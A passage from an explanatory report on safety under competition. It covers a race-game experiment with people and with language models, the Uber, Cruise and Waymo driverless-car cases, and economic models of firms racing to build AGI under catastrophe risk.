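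Each player took the role of a company competing with one other. In every round, each chose either Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point, worth 2p, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and after each later one. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, or 50 if they tied.

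At the end of the game, only a player who had won or tied risked losing everything. The probability was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, a player who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk.

These rules give a player a strong reason to choose Unsafe at least once. The table shows a player's expected points from a nine-round game, the average length under the rules.

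| | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both always choose Safe** | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| **Both always choose Unsafe** | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| **One Unsafe round against a rival who is always Safe** | 109 | 103 | 99 |

A single Unsafe round is enough to beat a Safe rival, and it adds little danger even with the highest cap. This may help explain why raising the cap from 60% to 90% had no visible effect. It does not explain why people kept choosing Unsafe so often, since two players who always chose it with a 90% cap would expect to earn almost nothing.

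After the first round, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time with each of the two higher caps and 64% of the time with the 10% cap. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% version after seeing the first results, and 69% of its players were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version. The difference in Unsafe choices was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for nationality and other characteristics, so it is weak evidence that a low risk encourages Unsafe play.

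### Reacting to the rival's last move

When their hypotheses failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. Results found this way are less reliable than successful predictions, because a researcher who tries enough comparisons will find some that look important by chance.

The clearest pattern was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. In the fullest statistical model the coefficient was 0.607 (p = 0.002), so a rival's Unsafe move raised the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 84% if the player's own last move had been Safe. A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 65% of the time. A different model, which allowed some pairs to be more inclined to Unsafe play throughout, gave a coefficient of only 0.282 (p = 0.057), so part of the apparent reaction may come from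 differences between pairs.

The experiment's title refers to falling behind, but the evidence that falling behind affected players' choices is mixed. The fullest model gives these changes in the odds of choosing Unsafe for each extra step a player was ahead.

| Player's last move | Rival's last move | Change in the odds of Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | −26% |
| Safe | Unsafe | −7% |
| Unsafe | Safe | +19% |
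| Unsafe | Unsafe | +23% |

Players who were ahead tended to be more cautious if they had just chosen Safe, and less cautious if they had just chosen Unsafe. The figure in the first row comes from a coefficient of −0.296 (p = 0.048), which was no longer statistically significant when Fernández Domingos and Han left out the player's first-round choice. The difference between the first and third rows is better supported (a coefficient of 0.466, p = 0.011). Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because players who like Unsafe moves get ahead by making them.

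The experiment's more basic limit is that every player had a rival. The results can suggest how people respond to a rival, but not whether they would have been more careful without one. Hill and Stein's survey varied the chance of a rival, but it recorded only what people said they would do.

### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play the same game. The team, which included Fernández Domingos and Han, compared 340 people with seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using 60 records of play for each model.

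| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human one, but the players behaved very differently. Pham and colleagues sorted the records into eleven common patterns of play. People used all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three and all of Claude Opus 5's into two. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the cap was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, whereas people's behaviour changed far less.

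The rival's last move was the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next, but it was a poor predictor for GPT-5-nano, whose choices depended more on the gap between the players. Adding a sentence about the company executive's appetite for risk to the models' instructions changed the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's attitude to risk, measured before the game, had almost no connection with how they played.

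It is unclear how well the seven models understood the game, because Pham and colleagues tested understanding in detail only on an eighth, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected earnings correctly only 17% of the time. The seven models may have done better, but a model can make a valid move without working out its consequences. Language models are therefore a poor substitute for people in this kind of research, even when their average behaviour looks human.

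### What the games leave out about companies

A game lets researchers change one rule at a time, which nobody can do to an industry. It can also show that a pattern is possible among people who know the rules and bear the risk themselves. If further experiments confirm that players copy one another's Unsafe moves, that would be a reason to expect one careless company to make others less careful.

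But the players were individuals competing for a prize of £2, without customers, regulators or colleagues to object. They could see exactly how safely their rival had just behaved, which companies often can't do. The options were labelled "Safe" and "Unsafe", which may also have affected the players' choices, and a manager deciding whether to shorten a test seldom sees such plain labels.

The game's most important omission is harm to other people. An Unsafe move endangered only the earnings of the player who made it. Companies whose products can injure strangers may be less careful than the players were. Mathematical models of AI races usually include a danger to everyone, but their results depend on assumptions about how companies behave. Researchers could test those assumptions more directly by giving some players no rival and by making Unsafe moves put other people's money at risk.

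## Driverless cars: accidents, permits and the cost of haste

Unlike the players in the online race game, a company that tests driverless cars on public roads endangers people outside the race, which is a hazard externality. But when one of these cars hurts someone, it is usually obvious whose car it was, and a government can revoke the company's permit. Uber and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), each had an accident that halted its testing or service, and both later gave up building their own driverless taxis, or robotaxis. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, expanded more gradually and now leads the American market.

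### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself with an operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the last few seconds before the crash. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

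| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg about 350 feet away and classed her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Reclassed her as an unknown object and assumed she was stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" |
| 2.6 | Classed her as a bicycle, at first stationary and then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Classed her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her |
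| 1.2 | Classed her as a bicycle directly ahead, found it could no longer steer around her, and began a one-second wait |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently |
| 0 | Hit her at 39 mph |

The sensors worked, but whenever the software reclassified an object, it deleted the object's earlier positions. A single position does not show movement, so after most of these changes the software treated a walking woman as stationary. Uber had also not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks, although the company's operators routinely encountered them and trained for them.

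Uber had added the one-second wait to stop false alarms from making the car brake violently. If braking within the software's limit could not prevent a collision after the wait, the car slowed gently instead of braking hard to reduce the impact.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with its emergency braking on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it probably overstates the system's performance somewhat.

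The only remaining safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving and looked up only about a second before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have prevented the crash.

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record how the software behaved. It then gave both jobs to one person with a simpler tablet, which allowed it to run more cars. A camera filmed the operators, but supervisors seldom checked the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the checks they did make caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones.

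The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash and blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture" for several failures that contributed to it. Uber's driverless-car division had over 1,000 employees but no safety department or formal safety plan. Its head of operations was also its safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management. According to *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (Sherman, 2018), a manager warned Uber's leaders a few days before the crash that the company's cars should not be "hitting things every 15,000 miles".

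### Uber's reasons to hurry

Uber began work on driverless cars years after Waymo. Travis Kalanick, Uber's chief executive until June 2017, saw them as essential to the company's survival and resented trailing Waymo, according to Levine and Somerville. Waymo's trade-secrets lawsuit against Uber made some of his messages public. CBS News' *Ex-Uber CEO Weaves Tale Of Google Betrayal In Legal Battle* quotes one from 2016 in which the engineer Anthony Levandowski proposed to "take all the shortcuts we can find". In another exchange that year, Kalanick agreed with Levandowski that second place was for losers.

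In early 2018, Uber's cars were struggling to average 13 miles before an operator had to intervene, while Waymo reported about 5,600 miles, according to 12 News. Waymo's figure came from California and Uber's from Arizona, and companies can count interventions differently, but neither is likely to explain a more than 400-fold difference. Uber still planned to open a driverless service in Arizona by December 2018, according to *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018).

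This is good evidence that Uber felt pressure to catch up, but the link between that pressure and the decisions that mattered in Tempe is only an inference. Kalanick and Levandowski had both left before Uber removed the second operator, and none of the NTSB's 19 findings concerns competition. But the two riskiest choices both saved time. Using one operator per car allowed more testing with the same staff, and switching off Volvo's braking avoided an engineering problem that Uber and Volvo solved within nine months of the crash.

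Uber also had a reason to hurry that did not depend on Waymo. It was losing a lot of money, and Morris reports that many observers thought its future depended on no longer paying drivers.

### What Cruise did not tell regulators

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car driven by a person hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly registered a side impact and did not detect her underneath, so the car then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet.

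Cruise (2024) published the law firm Quinn Emanuel's investigation of what happened next. By the following morning, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, including some who briefed officials that day. Those employees planned to play a 45-second video of the whole accident and answer any questions. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the whole video clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed their car for the first collision.

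San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments watched the whole video and discussed the dragging with Cruise. The federal road safety regulator received a copy within hours, but Cruise left the dragging out of the written reports it sent the regulator the next day and ten days after the accident. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, said it learned of the dragging from another agency. It suspended Cruise's permit on 24 October.

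Quinn Emanuel worked for Cruise and GM and did not interview the regulators, so its view that Cruise meant to disclose everything deserves some caution. But Fortune (2024) reported that the firm also criticised Cruise's managers for poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Cruise later admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

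In December 2024, GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis after spending more than $10 billion on the company. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The permit suspension had contributed to both problems, because it kept Cruise out of its main market while Waymo expanded there. But GM might have stopped funding such an expensive project anyway.

Cruise's collapse is better evidence about honesty than about haste. Quinn Emanuel did not examine whether Cruise had put its cars on the road too soon, and the DMV might have treated the same accident more leniently if Cruise had described it fully.

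### Waymo and Tesla

Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. In late 2025 it was still operating in only five cities, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. On 12 November 2025 it became the first company in the US to offer driverless rides on freeways, initially for some customers in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles (Bloomberg Law, *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on Freeways in First for US*, 2025). Waymo expanded slowly but was ahead of its rivals, so its example does not show that a company can start late, expand slowly and still win.

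California's rules are one reason companies have moved slowly. Companies must test with a safety driver and then without one, covering 50,000 miles at each stage, before they can apply to offer a service with ordinary cars (Fredly, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). To carry paying passengers, they also need approval from the California Public Utilities Commission. Waymo asked the commission in January 2026 for permission to expand and to use a new vehicle, and the commission agreed in August, six and a half months later (California Public Utilities Commission, 2026). In the meantime, Waymo gave Californians rides in the new vehicle but could not charge for them (Ars Technica, *Free Waymo rides in California?*, 2026).

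Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, when Texas did not yet require a state permit. An employee sat in the front passenger seat of each car to supervise. A supervised launch lets a company enter the market early with less danger, but it makes launch dates a poor measure of who is ahead. The next month Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the service would probably reach half the US population by the end of the year, but it came nowhere near that. In California, Waymo was the only company with a permit to offer the public a fully driverless service, according to the California State Assembly.

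By November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week. Its own analysis of over 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Fortune reported both figures in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026).

Waymo's freeway service lasted almost exactly a year. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to Long Beach Post's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another had tried to get past police who were holding back traffic. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reported that the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said nobody had been hurt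 and no cars had collided.

The ban covered only California, but Waymo also stopped its freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, its second such pause of the year. It kept its cars running on city streets. Waymo offered freeway rides in only five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one for a problem it could not yet fix, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

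### When haste is a bad bet

A company that launches early gains customers but takes a greater risk of losing its permit. Suppose that a leading company's business is worth $10 billion if it keeps testing for another year, or $11 billion if it launches now and keeps its permit. A trailing company's business is worth $2 billion if it waits, or $3 billion if it launches now and keeps its permit. If losing the permit would make either business worthless, how much risk should each company accept?

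| | Leader | Company that is behind |
|---|---|---|
| **Value if it waits** | $10 billion | $2 billion |
| **Value if it launches now and keeps its permit** | $11 billion | $3 billion |
| **Highest risk of losing the permit worth taking** | 9% | 33% |

With these invented figures, the leader's expected gain from launching now is $11 billion multiplied by its chance of keeping the permit. That is more than the $10 billion it would get by waiting only if the risk of losing the permit is below about 9%. The company that is behind gains the same $1 billion from haste but has less to lose, so it can accept a much larger risk. Uber was in this position. The threat of losing a permit may therefore have the least effect on the companies most tempted to rush.

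The threat of losing a permit also depends on regulators finding out what happened and acting on it. If only half of serious accidents lead to a lost permit, the leader can accept an 18% risk of such an accident, and the company behind it can accept 67%. Successfully hiding an accident has a similar effect, so the severe penalty for Cruise's omissions gives other companies a reason to be honest.

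Losing its permit mattered far more to Cruise than fines did, because it could no longer run its driverless service in California. The $500,000 that Cruise agreed to pay was about 0.005% of what GM had spent on the company.

Permits can restrain companies only where governments require them. San Francisco regulators quickly stopped Uber's tests after its cars ran red lights in December 2016. Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing with an operator on board, and it suspended Uber's tests only after Herzberg's death.

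Responsibility is also harder to assign when a car has a human operator, because the company can more easily shift the blame to that person. Arizona prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable for Herzberg's death, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. For driverless cars, California's 2026 rules let police cite the company itself for traffic violations, according to *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light* (Rodriguez, 2026).

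### The rivals carried on

Uber stopped its road tests the day after the Tempe crash and did not resume them for nine months. It then tested only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. It put a second person back in each car, kept Volvo's emergency braking on, and installed a camera system that sounded an alert when the operator looked away. In a simulation of the Tempe crash, Uber's newer software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided hitting Herzberg. Uber had become much more careful but had fallen further behind, and it sold the division in 2020.

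Several dozen other companies were still testing across the US in late 2019, and 62 had permits in California, according to the NTSB. Only 16 companies had sent the federal government a safety report, which was voluntary. Waymo also carried on after California suspended Cruise. In the year to November 2025, permit holders drove more than 9 million test miles in the state, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026).

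The punishments may still have worked. A company can learn from a rival's accident without taking its cars off the road, and a careful company had no obvious reason to stop because Uber had been careless. Such punishments can remove a careless competitor, but they do little to slow the race as a whole. Unlike a common rule, they applied to one company at a time and left its rivals free to gain customers while it was stopped.

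By 2026 only 36 companies had permits to test in California with a driver. It is unclear how much accidents contributed to the fall in numbers, since developing driverless cars is so expensive that many companies might have given up anyway.

The effect of care is also hard to separate from that of other advantages. Waymo had a head start of several years and a rich parent company, so it could probably be patient in a way that Uber could not. With so few companies to compare, the outcomes fit the idea that hasty companies lose, but they also fit the simpler explanation that the company with the best technology won.

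### The cost of waiting

If driverless cars are safer than human drivers, delaying them also causes injuries. If human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles and Waymo's cars have 82% fewer, every 10 million miles that people drive because a permit is late would add about 33 injury crashes. Because nobody can identify the victims of a delay, while the victims of driverless cars are known, regulators may be more cautious than the number of injuries justifies.

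A delay probably does less harm than this calculation suggests, because some passengers would otherwise have taken a bus or stayed at home, and robotaxis also drive without passengers between trips. The 82% figure comes from Waymo itself. Most of the miles it covers were driven before Waymo offered freeway rides to the public, so it cannot be used to tell whether the cars are safe on freeways. It also measures injuries, not deaths. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles driven, so even 270 million miles would normally include only about three deaths, too few for a precise comparison.

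Haste can delay a safer technology if it leads to an accident that takes cars off the road, and it saves no lives if the cars are not yet safer than human drivers. The case for moving faster is therefore much stronger for Waymo's city service in 2026 than it was for Uber in 2018, when Uber's cars struggled to go 13 miles without help.

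## Mathematical models of an AI race

A driverless-car company that causes an accident can lose its permit while its rivals carry on, but a catastrophe involving a very capable AI system could ruin the rivals too, and perhaps everyone else. Researchers have built mathematical models of how competitors would behave if they shared that danger, drawing on earlier models of patent races. In 1979 Loury linked the structure of a market to how much its firms invest in research, and in the 1980s Harris and Vickers modelled firms that watch each other's progress and may overtake each other or become discouraged after falling behind. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that research in those older models does not put everyone at risk.

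### How much safety a leader can afford

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score wins the only prize, and the race is not repeated. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

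A team values its own safe AI at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe AI at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by choosing a level below s − D. Winning is then worth at most s − D to it, because that is the chance that its AI would be safe. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

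s − D ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses the smaller of 1 and D/e.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If it tried 0.5, the second team could win with a level just under 0.3, and would prefer that to the payoff of 0.25 it would get from letting the leader win. With the same lead and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. The second team loses in both cases, but its threat to overtake makes the leader less careful.

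The danger also depends on what the teams know and how many there are. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2. The strongest possible team therefore leads the weakest by twice what a team gains by dropping all its precautions.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with two teams | With five teams |
|---|---|---|
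| **Nobody's capability, not even its own** | 0% | 60% |
| **Only its own capability** | 33% | 67% |
| **Everyone's capability** | 42% | 67% |

Disaster is always least likely when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, because teams then cannot tell when the race is close. When capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever the second team is near. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the biggest risks, but they seldom win. Public knowledge can still be safer than private knowledge. For example, two teams with enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5 have a 67% chance of disaster if capabilities are public and 78% if each knows only its own.

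Adding teams usually makes a disaster more likely, but it makes one less likely when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters far more than cutting corners. With enmity of 0.5 and capabilities of up to 5, going from two teams to five reduces the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%, because the strongest of five teams is less likely than the stronger of two to be weak enough to take risks.

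### Racing for a prize worth less than nothing

The teams in that model can choose any level of safety. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of the American research organisation RAND, two countries have a simpler choice between steady and accelerated development. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can replace human thinking in most economically or militarily important tasks.

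In a model of two countries racing to build AGI, the first to succeed gains A, and the other gains a smaller amount, B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the extra danger. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of being first falls from a half to x. If its rival stays steady, a country therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c by accelerating. If this is positive, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is negative, they are in an assurance game, in which each prefers steady development as long as the other does too.

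Suppose that A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.2. Accelerating alone is then worth 0.3 × 60 = 18 before subtracting the harm from the danger. If that harm is 10, each country accelerates whatever the other does. If it is 30, both can stay steady if each trusts the other. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate should always do the same, because it will suffer the harm anyway. This last result depends on the assumption that two accelerating countries are no more dangerous than one.

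Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly between accelerating and staying steady until one of them builds AGI. Restraint is easier to sustain while AGI is probably many rounds away, because the countries care more about what they earn in the meantime. Both will stay steady if AGI is distant enough, each threatens to accelerate permanently once the other does, and each earns more when both are steady than when both accelerate. As AGI gets closer, the threat deters less because finishing first matters more.

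*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, treats the danger as a probability instead of a fixed loss. If winning is worth W and a catastrophe would mean a loss of D, building AI alone is better than a mutual pause only if the chance of catastrophe is below W/(W + D). This threshold is 10% if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Above the threshold, the competitors are in an assurance game. A commenter objected that leaders might value winning much more highly than these examples assume, for instance if they hoped AI would save them from dying of old age. The author thought this might be true of some company heads but not of most people in government.

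Firms may race to build AGI even when they would prefer that nobody built it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting an industry's fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed and makes a catastrophe more likely. When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

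An invented example shows why. Suppose that AGI has a 40% chance of causing a disaster that would cost every firm 200, and that the firm that builds it gains 100 if it is safe. The expected value of building it is 60 − 80 = −20. But a firm that drops out while others continue still faces the expected loss of 80 and gives up any chance of the 100. Dziuda gave the same explanation to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work. The school suggests that it helps explain why some AI executives warn about the technology while spending billions on it. Tan argues similarly in *The Suicide Region* that because the United States and China would both suffer the same ruin, the ruin cancels out when each compares its options.

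The number of firms also affects which policies help. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but makes a catastrophe less likely when there are few firms and more likely when there are many. A limit on computing power could therefore make a catastrophe more likely in an industry with few firms, because they would have fewer resources for safety.

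### When danger can stop a race

Dropping out makes no difference in the example above because someone else will build AGI anyway. Fudenberg and Koh ask whether two firms that can each change speed at any time might slow down without a law or a binding agreement. In their model, safety research advances at a constant rate that neither firm controls. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that level, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any moment. The firms can race at full speed or keep pace with safety research.

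Suppose that a year at full speed raises a firm's own profit by about 20% and lowers its rival's by about 10%, and that safety research advances at half of full speed. If both firms race, their profits grow by about 10% a year. If both slow to the pace of safety research, profits grow by about 5%. Racing together therefore adds about 5% a year, which is worthwhile only if the annual risk of disaster is below 5%. But a firm whose rival will race regardless would lose half of its own 20% growth by slowing down, so it keeps racing until the risk exceeds 10%.

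| Annual risk of disaster once a firm is ahead of safety research | Stable behaviour |
|---|---|
| **Below 5%** | Both firms race |
| **5% to 10%** | Both race, or both keep pace with safety research |
| **Above 10%** | Both keep pace with safety research |

In the general case, let g be the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed, α the gain from a firm's own progress and β the loss from its rival's progress. The two limits are then (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. Faster safety research lowers both, because the firms give up less growth by waiting for it.

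The model is only partly reassuring. With these invented figures, two well-informed firms would race despite a 4% annual risk of a disaster that might also harm millions of other people, because each counts only its own lost profits. Firms already far beyond what safety research can handle would also keep racing, because waiting for the research to catch up would cost them too much.

Secrecy makes restraint even harder. In a second version of the model, each firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival releases a product, so a firm can build a lead in secret before its rival responds. If the firms discount future profits at 15% a year and the annual risk of disaster is 7%, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that mutual restraint is possible when the delay before a rival sees a firm's progress is no longer than about 4.7 years. At a risk of 5.5%, the limit is about one year. They suggest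 that outside evaluators with access to unreleased AI models could shorten the delay.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can never restart once they stop. Developing the technology is dangerous in this model, but using what already exists is not. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither will go beyond a certain limit, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too. If firms are slow to find out, both may race until disaster strikes. The same can happen if each firm suspects that the other would never stop, and when there is too little trust, racing until disaster is the only outcome.

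### Firms that wait for someone else to go first

Competition does not always make firms release a product too early. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) describes two firms that can each release an AI product now or test it privately and decide later. Releasing a product reveals whether it is safe, and the firm can withdraw it if it is unsafe. The products use similar methods, so one firm's release also provides evidence about the other's product.

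If private tests are perfect, firms learn nothing from releasing early, so two firms maximising their joint profit would both wait. Competing firms may still both release early to gain the first-mover advantage. This is more likely when their products are more similar, because an early lead is worth most if both products turn out to be safe. In some cases, each firm releases early only because it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by "fear of missing out".

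If private tests are poor, a firm may prefer to let its rival take the risk of an early release, then learn from the result. One or both firms may therefore wait, even though their combined profit would be highest if both released early. As the chance that a product is unsafe rises, the firms go from releasing too early to waiting too long. At still higher risks, neither firm releases early, whether they compete or cooperate.

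"Too long" is judged here by the firms' profits, not the public interest. In this model, when a disaster would do great harm to society, it is usually best for neither firm to release early, so a firm that waits for its rival may benefit the public. The same reasoning could apply to driverless cars, which Choi and colleagues mention as another technology whose makers share similar risks.

In this model, a single firm should pay for only part of the harm it causes. It receives only part of the benefits, so paying for all of the harm would make it too cautious. If customers gain four times as much as the firm does, the firm should pay for a fifth of the harm. If two firms compete, a further measure would be needed, such as reducing the first-mover advantage or regulating the firms directly.

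### Eighteen months or 69

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much faster AI companies would go if they competed than if they were under a common rule. It models three companies during a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. Going more slowly allows more safety research before each new level of capability, but it also prolongs exposure to the danger at each level.

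A company in this model hurries partly to earn profits sooner and partly to improve its chance of winning a large commercial prize. The hazard externality makes each company hurry more, because a catastrophe would destroy all three businesses but each company considers only its own loss.

Gan measures the strength of these motives by how much a month's delay must reduce the accumulated hazard before a company will accept it. With impatience alone, the required reduction would be 0.25%. The hazard externality triples this to 0.75%, because each of the three companies counts only a third of the danger it adds. The contest for the prize adds another 7.5 percentage points, bringing the total to 8.25%. A racing company therefore requires a reduction about 33 times as large as the industry would under a common rule.

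| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Three companies race** | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **Speed does not affect who wins the prize** | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| **Common rule** | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| **Common rule with at most 12 months' delay** | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The first row is an assumption. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would choose to spend 50%. The model can show how much a common rule would change that scenario, but not whether the scenario is likely. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25%, a common rule would reduce it to 3.8%. If that chance were below about 11.8%, no strength of contest would make companies choose to spend 50%. Surveys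 of AI researchers give median estimates of only 5% to 10%, although Gan argues that these are general estimates and that the figure for a full-speed takeoff should be higher.

The 69 months would also require companies to stop nearly all capability research. A rule that delayed progress by no more than a year would leave the chance of catastrophe at almost one in two.

Companies offset part of the benefit of higher safety spending by speeding up. If all three had to spend 25% of their computing power on safety instead of 5%, they would raise their spending on capability research from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. The White House accord of September 2026 provides for safety audits but does not limit speed, so Gan expects that it will not slow the race.

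### Whether one firm's restraint slows the others

A company considering whether to slow down alone would get different advice from each model.

| Model | What rivals do when one competitor holds back |
|---|---|
| **Armstrong and colleagues** | Overtake it, if it is more careful than its lead allows |
| **Abraham and colleagues** | Accelerate in a prisoner's dilemma, but stay steady in an assurance game if they trust it |
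| **Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues** | Slow down, if its commitment is credible |
| **Fudenberg and Koh, firms that can restart** | Catch up and then slow down, or race past it, depending on what each expects |
| **Fudenberg and Koh, firms that stop for good** | Stop too, if the danger is high enough and they learn of it quickly |
| **Gan** | Slow down or speed up, depending on the prize |

The differences between the models come mainly from what a rival gains or loses when a competitor slows down. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the rival sees a chance to win a prize that nobody can take back. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, losing to a slower, safer competitor is presumably less frightening, so the rival has less need to hurry.

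In Gan's model, when one company slows down, each rival's chance of winning the prize rises, which gives the rival reasons for both caution and haste. It has reason to be cautious because it now has more to lose in a catastrophe. But if its chance was one in three, it is now closer to one in two, where a month's lead changes the odds by more, so it also has reason to hurry. For small changes, the reason for caution is stronger if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times as valuable as the rest of a company's business, where N is the number of companies. This is always true with two companies. With three, the prize must be more than three times as valuable, and with four, more than eight times.

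Gan assumes three companies and a prize exactly three times as valuable, so a small slowdown by one company has no effect on the others, though a drastic one has some. If one company cut its capability research to 0.06% of its computing power, the other two would cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the improvement a common rule would bring.

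None of these models has predicted what a real company did. The choice between them depends on facts that nobody has measured, above all the size of the prize. Players in the online race game tended to copy a rival's unsafe move, which is weak evidence that rivals respond in kind.

### What openness reveals

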